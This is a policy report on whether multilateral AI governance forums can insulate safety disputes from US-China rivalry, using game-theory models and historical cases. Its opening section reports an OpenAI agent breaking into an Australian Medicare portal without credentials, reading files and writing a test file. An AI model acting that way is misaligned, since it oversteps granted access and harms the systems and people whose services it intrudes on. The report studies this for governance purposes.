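# Can multilateral AI governance bodies insulate safety disputes from wider rivalry?

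## What it would mean to keep a safety dispute separate

Multilateral AI governance bodies are organisations and recurring meetings in which three or more governments discuss the risks of AI, share information about them or try to agree on rules. Some of those governments are rivals. The United States and China compete over trade, advanced chips and military power, and both treat AI as a source of advantage. If they disagree about a dangerous AI system, the dispute may stay limited to that system or become part of their wider rivalry. How far an international body can keep the two separate is an open question, and a small incident in Australia is a good place to start.

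### The Medicare incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent at the US company OpenAI was researching medical spending. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running code. This one lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The fullest chronology is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of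 emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

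The Australian government responded fairly mildly, mainly by planning new laws for future incidents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conveyed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His defence minister said the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The company then apologised and created a task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and Albanese called the hack minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

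Suppose the company had been Chinese and the portal American, or the other way round, with every technical fact the same. An intelligence service checking whether it could write to a government server might also leave a test file there. Services Australia could confirm for itself that the weakness existed, and did so by 15 September. But the best evidence of why the agent exploited it is in the company's own records, and a rival's investigators would have little hope of seeing them and little reason to trust what they were shown. Twelve weeks of silence would look like concealment. The mild outcome in Australia depended on officials believing that the incident was an accident, and officials in a rival state might well not have believed it.

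That is a guess about something that did not happen, but people who follow the relationship have similar events in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for an alert between Washington and Beijing.

Even between allies, the safety dispute arose alongside others. Washington had already criticized Australia for banning under-16s from social media. Australia had also refused OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training models, and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes the breach as adding to that friction. In October, a parliamentary committee's early advice to the government called for both independent experts inside AI companies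 and a review of copyright settings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that either government made the safety question depend on the copyright question.

### Four kinds of safety dispute

A safety dispute is a disagreement between states about a dangerous AI system, an AI incident, or compliance with a safety commitment. The Medicare incident never became one by this definition, because it remained between a government and a foreign company. But four different disputes could have grown out of it.

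One question in a safety dispute is what caused the incident. OpenAI admitted that its agent had carried out the intrusion, so Australia did not have to prove it. Without the admission, someone would have had to trace the intrusion to a model and the model to a developer, then decide whether a person had ordered it. That work is mostly technical and depends on access to logs.

Another kind of dispute is about whether a state or its companies kept a commitment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying a government was at their discretion, so in June 2026 Albanese could say he was disappointed but could not accuse OpenAI of violating a reporting duty. Such an accusation will be possible once a duty exists, but the government does not plan to introduce its bill until 2027, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*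 (2026) quotes the official review as recommending only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. An agreement between states would also have to define what counts as an incident and how quickly the warning must come, or the parties will argue about those terms instead.

Most of the anger in Australia was about what information OpenAI owed the government, how soon, and through which channel. Disclosure is awkward for everyone. Australian officials published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, and while they were preparing their announcement, staff worried that OpenAI would go public first. Disclosure is much more awkward between rivals, because a full account of how an agent broke into a server is also a set of instructions for breaking into it, and a full account of why the agent did so may reveal how the developer trains its models.

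The last kind of dispute is about the remedy, specifically whether a safety rule is really a trade restriction in disguise. The Australian committee proposed that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in the country. American firms could largely accept this from Australia as a safety measure. If the United States imposed it on Chinese firms, the Chinese government would probably see it as a way to extract trade secrets or keep competitors out, and it could be right. A rule can reduce a real danger and also favour domestic companies. The dispute is then about whether the rule's restrictions are proportionate to the danger, which can't be settled by checking log files.

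### Linkage, insulation and three tests

Issue linkage means making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another, by agreement or by threat. A state might agree to share incident reports if another relaxes its chip rules, or threaten to walk out of tariff talks if a finding is published. Insulation means keeping a dispute's handling and its consequences separate from unrelated conflicts between the same states. States can do this even if they dislike each other and continue to compete. A forum could also be fully insulated without being successful, if it does nothing that anyone cares about.

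Three tests make the idea concrete enough to check against cases:

1. The forum keeps working when relations between its members get worse.
2. Its findings do not simply follow alliances.
3. A dispute inside the forum does not trigger measures outside it.

A channel between two governments can pass the test of continued work only when relations between them are strained. The governments must also keep using the channel, since it can exist without being used. In August 2022, China suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to unfreeze it, but *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a UA.News article relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reports that contacts through it remained limited. The disruption therefore lasted longer than the fifteen months of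 formal suspension.

Allies often share evidence and are sometimes right, so a finding that lines up with an alliance proves little about whether the investigator was independent. A finding that goes against the side the investigator's own government supports, or that clears a rival, is much better evidence of independence. Such findings are rare, so this test will often be inconclusive.

The third test is whether a safety dispute causes damage elsewhere, through tariffs, sanctions, new export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips), or the suspension of unrelated talks. Some cases are hard to classify. If a forum finds a model dangerous and a member state bans it, the ban is a safety measure and insulation has held. But if the member state cuts off chips to the entire country where the model was developed, people will disagree in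 good faith about whether this was a safety measure or retaliation.

### Five linkage routes

A forum fails these tests when something links the safety dispute to the wider rivalry. This can happen in at least five ways, and a single event can involve several of them at once. The list is a working classification made for this report, not an established one.

The most familiar is *bargaining*, where one side will move on safety only if the other makes a concession elsewhere. The US-China talks of 2026 make this easy because they cover AI and trade together. In September the two teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists what the year's earlier summits between Donald Trump and Xi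 Jinping produced: better communication on AI risks, a framework for tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods, and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. None of this shows that anyone traded one item for another.

*Retaliation* looks similar, but here a government suspends safety talks to punish an unrelated act. The hotline suspended in August 2022 is a clear example, because it was a channel for avoiding accidents and the visit that prompted the suspension was about Taiwan. A retaliating government isn't asking for a concession on safety, so the forum has nothing to offer that would bring it back.

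*Mistrust* can affect a safety dispute without anyone deciding that it should. Hostility on one issue affects how officials interpret evidence on another, as would have happened with the test file on the Medicare server in the rival version of the story. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. An official who already holds that view will have some trouble believing a message from Beijing that a Chinese agent has escaped control by accident.

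The *alliance* route involves third states taking sides. If a Chinese agent had breached the Medicare portal, the United States, as Australia's ally, would have had every reason to get involved. Commercial ties can also lead states to take sides. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes Xi's proposal for an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform among the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. A government whose ministries use one side's models has a stake in any verdict on whether those models are safe.

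*Shared subject matter* may be the hardest to deal with. The same chips and models matter for safety, profit and war, so a safety dispute can become part of the rivalry even if nobody deliberately links the two. On 20 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models. The US Commerce Department had moved that Monday to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Bessent may be sincere about the separation, but if a technological lead counts as a safety measure, every dispute about the lead is also a safety dispute.

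The routes call for different defences. Governments choose whether to bargain or retaliate, so they can at least promise not to, and an agreement can set a penalty for breaking that promise. A promise does nothing about mistrust, though better evidence might help, and it does very little about shared subject matter. Alliances fall in between, since a government may side with a partner on purpose or because it sees only the partner's evidence.

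### The forums

Four multilateral efforts matter most. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence, while the dialogue is a regular meeting open to all member states. The remit of both bodies excludes military AI. The second effort is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host shapes the agenda, and each summit usually produces a non-binding declaration. The third is a network of national AI institutes, set up in 2024, which connects government bodies that test and study advanced models. It includes those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but not China. The fourth is the World AI Cooperation Organization,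 which China's Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as its intended seat.

The UN bodies, the summits and the network have no power to investigate an incident like the Medicare one or to rule on who was at fault. Much of the case for insulation therefore has to rest on forums that dealt with other subjects and on designs that nobody has tried.

The US-China incident channel is bilateral, so it falls outside the question, but it is a useful comparison, partly because it is where one of the two main rivals prefers to talk. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Two months earlier, however, his government had agreed to set up this channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The commitment is thin. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly,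 Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that US officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. As of mid-November, however, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

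The comparison also helps show what a multilateral body adds. With only two parties, no other members can take sides, so the alliance route is mostly closed, but the other four remain open. The planned task is also limited to passing on a warning, without deciding who caused the incident or whether a safety rule is protectionist. If the two governments cannot keep even that separate from their disputes over Taiwan and chips, a larger forum with a wider remit has a harder job, unless its additional members provide something the rivals lack, such as investigators both will believe.

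## When linking issues helps agreement and when it spreads failure

Bargaining across issues can pull a safety dispute into a wider rivalry, but it is also how many agreements get made. A government that wants nothing on AI safety may want something on tariffs, which a forum that deals only with safety can't offer. Insulating safety disputes can therefore prevent some agreements. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely what is lost by keeping issues separate, and when linking them leaves everyone worse off.

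### How a package can pass when neither deal does

Suppose state A wants state B to report AI incidents promptly, which would benefit A by 5 but hurt B by 2 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. B wants A to lower a tariff, which would benefit B by 6 but hurt A by 3. (These numbers, like those in the later examples, are made up to show the logic.) Each state refuses the other's request on its own because it would only lose by agreeing. If they combine the two requests in one deal, A gains 2 and B gains 4, so both have a reason to sign.

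A can offer a concession on another issue instead of paying for the reports. Governments rarely use direct cash payments, as the economist Paola Conconi notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (2018), a survey of the theory.

The exchange argument goes back to Tollison and Willett's *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979). They presented mutual gain as an additional reason for linkage, because in most of the well-publicized cases of their time, countries with power on one issue seemed to be trying to extend it to others. A deal offered for mutual gain can have exactly the same terms as one offered as pressure, and a rival will tend to assume it is pressure.

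*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) compares cases in which the Nixon administration linked trade to security with cases in which it refused to. From 1969 to 1972, President Richard Nixon sought limits on Japan's textile exports to the United States, and he got them by tying textiles to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture under American occupation. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American textile industry, and Washington had similar leverage over them, yet Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger resisted every push to link security and trade there. Musgrave explains the difference with a model in which the president proposes a deal and both Congress and the foreign government can veto it. He concludes that a leader's independence at home may matter more for resisting a link than for forcing one. If he's right, insulating safety disputes depends partly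 on domestic politics, since a government has to be able to refuse when its own legislators want it to use its leverage.

Adding an issue can also prevent a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats issues as things that negotiators can add or subtract. An addition may create a range of acceptable deals, or widen, shrink or destroy an existing one. Suppose B's legislature will approve the package only if A also relaxes a control on chip exports, which would reduce A's payoff by 8 and increase B's by 1. A now loses 6 overall, and B's total gain of 5 is too small to offset that loss. The two governments would do better to drop the chip item, but if the legislature insists on it, they lose the incident reports too.

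Long agendas also slow negotiations. Conconi observes that bargaining costs rise with the number of issues and the number of countries, which may explain why linkage is more common in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones. A multilateral AI body would already include many countries, and linking issues would raise its bargaining costs further.

Timing is also a problem for this exchange. A can lower its tariff on a fixed date, but B owes nothing until one of its AI systems misbehaves. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that whoever moves first in such a sequence risks being exploited and has to trust the other side. A would also have trouble knowing whether B had cheated, because a year without reports could mean that B had no incidents or that it didn't report them.

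### How one issue can enforce another

No court can make a great power keep a promise, so an agreement between great powers lasts only if each expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Let *g* be the one-time gain from cheating and *c* the yearly loss once the other side stops cooperating in response. Let *D* be the discount factor, meaning what a benefit one year away is worth today. With *D* = 0.8, next year's benefit counts for 80% of its full value, the following year's for 64%, and so on. If cooperation ends for good, the total loss is *c* × (*D* + *D*² + *D*³ + …), which adds up to *c* × *D*/(1 − *D*). Cooperation therefore holds if

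*g* ≤ *c* × *D*/(1 − *D*).

With *D* = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so a cheater loses four times *c*. Suppose two states have one agreement on safety and another on trade. They can enforce each separately, or link the two so that cheating on either ends both. If they are linked, a state that cheats on one will lose both, so it might as well cheat on both. Linking therefore combines the gains from cheating as well as the losses.

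| | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Yearly loss (*c*) | Total loss (4 × *c*) | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First case:** safety alone | 6 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Trade alone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Linked | 10 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| **Second case:** safety alone | 6 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Trade alone | 15 | 3 | 12 | No |
| Linked | 21 | 5 | 20 | No |

In the first case, the trade agreement has 8 to spare and the safety agreement is 2 short, so the linked package has 6 to spare and both agreements hold. In the second case, the safety agreement would hold alone with 2 to spare, but the trade agreement is 3 short, so the linked package is 1 short and both fail.

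States that foresaw the second result would keep the issues apart. Failure can still spread if something such as a treaty rule or a legislature forces the issues together, or if the gains and losses change after signing. In the first case, if the gain from cheating on trade rose from 4 to 11, the trade agreement would still hold by itself because the loss would be 12. But cheating on the linked agreement would bring a gain of 17 and a loss of 16, so that agreement would collapse.

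This model began as a theory of price-fixing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, asked when firms that compete in several markets can collude more effectively than firms that meet in only one. They also found a case where the extra contact makes no difference. As Conconi restates it for governments, linking gains nothing if the governments are alike, the issues are alike and the payoffs on one issue don't depend on the other. For example, if two copies of the failing safety agreement are linked, the gain from cheating doubles to 12 and the loss doubles to 8, so the pair fails just as each one did alone. Linking can help only if the loss from cheating on one of the issues is larger than the gain.

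In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo analyzes linkage between issues that affect each other. If the issues are substitutes, success on one makes the other matter less, so losing both at once hurts more than the two losses would separately, and linking strengthens the punishment. If they are complements, each is worth more when the other is going well. Losing one already makes the other worth less, so linking weakens the punishment. In that case, Spagnolo recommends giving the issues to separate, independent national agencies. This is a reason to insulate issues from each other that is unrelated to keeping tempers down.

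It isn't obvious whether AI safety and trade are substitutes, but they probably are, because a channel for incident warnings is worth more when trade relations are bad and each government is quicker to suspect an attack. Linking them would deter cheating better, since a government that cheated could lose both, but a breakdown would also remove the channel when the two governments most needed it.

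The table also simplifies by showing each agreement as either holding or failing, while real agreements achieve varying degrees of cooperation. Conconi reports a model of trade and pollution by Nuno Limão in which linking two independent issues increases cooperation on one but reduces it on the other. A government that used trade to enforce a safety agreement might have to accept higher tariffs than it could otherwise have negotiated.

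Susanne Lohmann added domestic politics to this kind of model in 1997. By Musgrave's account, she showed that involving domestic actors can make negotiators' commitments more credible. He objects that her setup, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, assumes that both sides are worse off without cooperation. In many negotiations, failure leaves the status quo in place, and a government that can live with it has less to fear from a linked threat.

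### Breakdown by accident

In the simplest version of these models, cooperation ends only when somebody cheats. Cooperation between real governments can also end because of a misread incident, a change of government or a visit that one side considers a provocation. Suppose each issue has a 5% chance of breaking down this way in any year, independently of the others. A separate safety forum then has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of lasting ten years. A forum linked to one other issue survives only if neither breaks down, so its chance is about 36% (0.95²⁰). With five linked issues, the chance is about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

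That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of separation. A crisis over Taiwan could damage trade talks and safety talks in the same week even if no agreement linked them, and one dispute can lead to others, a pattern the political scientist David Dreyer calls an issue spiral. If both issues always broke down in the same years, the linked forum would last as long as the separate one. And in the first case from the table, a separate safety forum can't be sustained at all, so a linked forum with a 36% chance of lasting ten years is the better option.

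The risk of accidents also makes cheating more tempting, because the threat of ending cooperation is weaker when cooperation may well end anyway. Each future year counts only if cooperation on both issues has lasted until then. At a 5% risk per issue, this reduces the linked multiplier from 4 to about 2.6. The linked agreement in the first case still holds, because cheating gains 10 and loses about 10.4. At 6%, the loss falls to about 9.6 and the agreement fails. An agreement that would otherwise have worked can therefore fail just because governments expect accidents.

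In these models, punishment lasts forever, but real governments can reconcile. A six-month punishment does less harm after an accident, but it also does less to deter cheating.

### Rules that require or forbid linkage

With more than two countries, a state can also stay out and benefit from the others' caution. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi, 2001) compares three sets of rules for this situation, using trade and cross-border pollution as the example. Under conditionality, a country must cooperate on both issues to be admitted to an agreement on either. Separation forbids using sanctions on one issue to enforce cooperation on the other, which is close to what insulation would mean in a treaty. Under open rules, countries can combine issues and partners as they like.

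Making trade benefits conditional on environmental commitments works best when the environmental stakes are small compared with the gains from trade. When compliance is expensive, this can backfire, because a country may find it better to stay out of both the trade and environmental agreements. Some proposals for AI governance face the same risk because they would make trade access depend on meeting safety rules. A government that thinks a safety limit would make it lose a military lead may reject the limit and give up the trade as well.

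Separating issues has two opposing effects in Conconi's model. It removes a way to punish countries that defect. But it can also make it harder for the remaining countries to sustain a smaller agreement, which leaves the defector nothing to free-ride on and makes defecting less attractive. The second effect appears only when the temptation to free-ride is large compared with the gains from trade cooperation. Overall, she finds that no rule is best in general.

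Separating issues also favors one side over the other. In a model by Brian Copeland that Conconi's survey describes, countries that export polluting goods want a binding free-trade agreement before environmental talks begin, because it strengthens their position in those talks. Importers of those goods want to negotiate trade and the environment together. A similar split seems likely over AI. A country that depends on imported chips would want its access guaranteed before it discussed safety, while the country that controls the chips would rather negotiate both at once. The country that controls the chips may therefore see a proposal to insulate safety talks as a request to give up leverage.

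### The evidence from alliances and farm trade

How often linkage helps is hard to measure, mainly because failed negotiations leave few records. A collection of treaties shows which ones contained a trade clause, but not how many talks failed after somebody had offered one.

For *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast combined a database of alliance treaties with failed alliance negotiations, which he found by reading diplomatic histories. In one, from 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open those colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

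Poast then used matching to pair negotiations in which someone had offered trade cooperation with similar negotiations in which nobody had, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. In his later work, he matched negotiations on criteria including the size of the smallest army involved, the number of states negotiating and whether a major crisis was under way or close. Matching makes it less likely that the results reflect offers being made in easier negotiations, though it can't correct for differences he didn't measure. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that an economic offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points in European alliance talks from 1860 to 1945.

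This large effect rests on few cases. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in agreement. Only 20 of the 308 included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers were about trade. Historians may also have left out offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allows for this, the effect for 1860 to 1945 is at most 23 points.

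The same article finds no benefit from 1815 to 1859, when an offer of trade cooperation lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points, although Poast warns that the sample is small and the result needs great caution. A side payment only works if the other government wants it, and Poast had expected no benefit in this period because governments valued trade agreements less before the Anglo-French free-trade treaty of 1860 and many suspected Britain's motives for promoting them.

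Poast also tested whether linked promises last, in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013). He studied buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are fighting or have recently fought. They are risky allies because their neighbours often invade them. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those with other alliances, and fewer attacks by third parties. Their allies also broke the terms less often. Poast's summary article limits the findings on both credibility and agreement to 1860 to 1945. He also credits earlier critics of linkage with another possible explanation, that states may add issues to a treaty mostly when agreement on the main issue was already likely. A country that cares enough about its ally to want a trade clause might have defended it anyway.

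Farm trade provides more recent evidence. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Farmers' lobbying made agriculture one of the hardest sectors to open. Davis found that both Japan and Europe liberalized more when an institution tied farm products to industrial goods in the same negotiation. The wider stakes brought other interest groups into the debate, so farmers were no longer the only ones lobbying. Poast objects that she used the institutional setting of the talks as a stand-in for actual offers to link issues. Some of the effect may therefore come from the institutions rather than from linkage.

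Other evidence is less encouraging. Musgrave cites work by Michael Tomz that found little evidence that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade. Some linkage also lacks legal force. Conconi reports a comparison of 14 EU trade agreements with 14 American ones. The EU agreements contained almost four times as many provisions on subjects outside the remit of the World Trade Organization (WTO), but many of those provisions were not legally enforceable.

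### Why rivals are a harder case

None of this evidence on issue linkage is about two rivals using trade to support a security agreement with each other. States negotiating an alliance usually have a common enemy, and the United States, Japan and the EU were cooperating on defence while they argued about beef and rice. Buffer states are closer to the AI governance problem because they lie between two rivals, but in Poast's data the buffer state's agreement is with an ally.

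In the exchange model, a rival may object to the other side's gains as such. The earlier package gave A 2 and B 4, but A may fear that B will turn some of its gain into military power. If A counts each unit that B gains as half a unit lost to itself, A's net benefit is zero. If it counts more than half, A rejects the package, even though both would have been better off with it.

The enforcement model depends on both sides expecting the relationship to last. In the first case from the table, leaving accidents aside, the linked agreement fails if the discount factor falls below about 0.71. A government that expects a war, or even a new round of sanctions, may not value future cooperation that highly. Both sides also need some remaining cooperation that they can threaten to withdraw. American controls already restrict chip sales, and even the trade truce between the United States and China is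 temporary.

Even so, having several issues in dispute arguably helps adversaries in particular, because it makes their threats easier to believe. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which one state says what it would fight for. If there is only one issue, the opponent learns nothing from words alone, since every state would claim to be determined. If there are two, a state can make its claim about one more believable by admitting that it doesn't care much about the other. In Trager's numerical example, such an admission raises the opponent's belief that the state would fight over the first issue from 60% to 100%. Trager cites President John F. Kennedy, who cared about Berlin and told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961, "We are not now talking about Laos".

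A safety-only forum can't provide this kind of comparison. The loss is probably small, because governments that keep safety separate still discuss other issues elsewhere. Trager also reports political scientist James Morrow's warning that states can take an offer to link issues as a sign of weakness, and rivals are the most likely to do so.

Rivals may need to keep issues separate even more than friends do. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie, 2014) argues that international institutions help most where cooperation is hardest, because states there fear political hold-up. They avoid otherwise worthwhile investments that would give another state the power to demand political concessions. A government that relied on a rival's incident warnings instead of building its own safety monitoring would face this risk, because the rival could withhold the warnings until it won a concession on tariffs. If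 the rival could make a believable promise never to do that, the warnings would be worth relying on. *WTO Membership as a Commitment Strategy* (Carnegie, 2015) argues that the WTO makes such promises more believable in trade by giving members more to lose if they break their commitments.

A later chapter, *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (Carnegie, 2015), argues that institutions that solve hold-up problems in one area push coercion into others. If that holds for AI, a well-protected safety forum could lead rivals to press each other harder on other issues. Conversely, strong trade rules might make an unprotected safety forum the easiest place to apply pressure.

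### What an insulated body gives up

Without side payments, an insulated body can only make agreements that each member would accept for the safety benefits alone. B's incident reports were worth 5 to A, and B lost 2 by sharing them. A can no longer offer a tariff cut in return, but it can offer its own reports. If those are worth 3 to B and A loses 2 by sharing them, A gains 3 overall and B gains 1, so the exchange works inside the forum. This requires each side to have safety information that the other wants, as the United States and China probably do. A country with no frontier AI developers has much less to offer and would need some other reason to take part.

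The loss of outside enforcement is harder to make up. In the first case from the table, the safety agreement alone fell 2 short of deterring cheating, and trade covered the gap. An insulated forum would have to close that gap itself, by reducing the gain from cheating from 6 to 4 or by raising the yearly value of cooperation from 1 to 1.5. Faster detection would help reduce the gain, because a cheater would have less time to benefit. To raise the value of cooperation, the forum would have to provide something members would miss, such as early warnings or technical help after an incident.

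Either might be enough for an agreement on incident reports, where hiding a single failure brings a limited advantage. But if breaking a promise not to build a certain kind of system could bring a lasting military lead, the gain from cheating might be 60 instead of 6, and it's difficult to think of any service from a safety forum that a government would miss that much.

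## How one dispute draws in others, with Europe's crises of 1905 to 1912

Governments can link issues on purpose, but disputes also lead to further disputes without anyone planning it. This is Dreyer's issue spiral, and it could ruin a safety forum even if every member sincerely promised not to use the forum for bargaining or punishment.

### How an issue spiral works

Dreyer's *One Issue Leads to Another* describes the mistrust route, which begins when two states disagree about a single issue and leave it unsettled. Each comes to hold an *enemy image* of the other, a belief that the other state is inherently threatening. Officials with such an image accept information that fits it and ignore or reinterpret information that doesn't.

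New issues then appear in several ways. Something nobody minded before, such as a vaguely drawn border, starts to look dangerous. One government may seize something because it expects the other to seize it first. Or it may take something to use as leverage in the original dispute, which is the bargaining route pursued by threat. The other government doesn't think of itself as a threat, so it seldom recognises any of this as defensive. It sees unprovoked aggression and becomes more suspicious about the first issue too.

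As issues accumulate, the total stakes rise, which Dreyer argues makes war more attractive. In a hypothetical case, a war would cost a state 10 and give it a 60% chance of winning everything in dispute. Fighting over a single issue worth 4 would bring an expected gain of 2.4, which is less than the war's cost. With five such issues, the expected gain would be 12, which is more than the cost.

A state also stands to lose more by giving way when other issues are open. Suppose a state yields on an issue worth 2, and its rival then becomes 20 percentage points more likely to press for, and get, each of six other things worth 4 apiece. The expected loss from yielding is 2 + 6 × 0.2 × 4, or 6.8, compared with 2 if no other issues were open. A forum that kept a safety dispute separate would bring the loss back down to 2, but only if the rival drew no conclusions from the concession, and a treaty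 can't control what a rival concludes.

Higher stakes alone don't explain war. War destroys value, so two states with five disputes could still do better by dividing up the issues peacefully, and having five things to trade should make that easier. For more disputes to lead to war, something else must prevent a bargain. In Dreyer's account, the enemy image prevents one, because each government comes to see the other as the main obstacle to settling anything.

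### What the evidence for spirals can show

Dreyer's main case is the war between China and Vietnam in 1979. China had supported North Vietnam for decades, including against the United States, but Hanoi took President Nixon's 1972 visit to China as a betrayal and moved closer to the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders began to fear encirclement. Clashes followed in 1973 along a land border that had always been ill-defined but had caused little trouble before. That December Hanoi announced it would look for oil in the Gulf of Tonkin. In January 1974 China seized the Paracel Islands from South Vietnamese troops, partly to keep Hanoi and the Soviets from getting them first. In 1975 Hanoi occupied islands in the Spratlys, which China also claimed, and the two governments started competing for influence over Cambodia.

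The last issue was Vietnam's treatment of its ethnic Chinese residents. The Vietnamese government had come to see them as a possible fifth column, and it expelled many from the border areas, partly to weaken China's claims there. China formally raised the issue in 1978. Dreyer counts seven open issues by the time Vietnam invaded Cambodia that December. China attacked Vietnam two months later to "teach Vietnam a lesson", and a month of fighting caused an estimated 45,000 casualties.

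Accumulation of this sort is common. Dreyer's data cover 173 strategic rivalries, lasting relationships in which two states regard each other as competitors and enemies. In 82 of them, the rivals contended over more than one of four types of issue: territory, regional or global standing, ideology, and ethnic or religious identity. A single type mainly drove the other 91. The count doesn't measure how often accumulation ends in war, and it may understate accumulation, because two rivals with three separate border disputes and nothing else would have only one type of issue.

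The main objection is that Dreyer may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Governments that hate each other find more things to quarrel about and are also more likely to fight, so the number of issues could be a symptom of hostility. In Dreyer's own theory the enemy image produces the new issues, so the disagreement is over whether those issues then add to the hostility.

The China-Vietnam case offers some support, because historians whom Dreyer cites connect particular moves to earlier disputes. One argues that the border incidents and the oil dispute gave China a sense of urgency about the Paracels. But the case doesn't show what would have happened with the same hostility and fewer issues. The first item on Dreyer's list, China's competition with Vietnam and the Soviet Union for regional influence, is also hard to distinguish from the rivalry itself. And Dreyer chose a case that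 he knew had ended in war. His shorter second case, Thailand's entry into the Vietnam War, ended in war too, although it suggests that a spiral can occur without a territorial dispute.

Dreyer's dissertation, *The Dynamics of International Rivalry* (2008), avoids relying on one or two cases by examining the 173 rivalries from 1816 to 2000. It found that military conflict was more likely where issues had accumulated. But that association would also appear if hostility caused both the issues and the fighting. The evidence would be stronger if an issue arose for outside reasons, such as the discovery of oil under disputed waters, and relations then worsened on unrelated subjects too.

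Other findings fit Dreyer's theory less well. *Issue Rivalries* (Mitchell and Thies, 2011) studied disputes over borders, rivers and maritime zones in the Americas and Western Europe. Pairs of states with two or more such disputes at once used military force more often than states that were not rivals, but they also used peaceful negotiation more often. Their disputes did not escalate to deaths or war. Only earlier military incidents over the same issue put states on a path to war. The study left out ideology and prestige, which an AI dispute would probably involve, so its result may not apply to AI. If it does, a state's first forceful response to an AI incident would matter more than how many other disputes it had with the state responsible.

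### Morocco and the conference at Algeciras

Europe's crises before 1914 show the effect of allies, which Dreyer's two-state model leaves out. In 1904 Britain and France settled several colonial quarrels in the Entente Cordiale. Britain accepted that France would have the leading role in Morocco, which was still an independent sultanate. The agreement contained no promise of military help.

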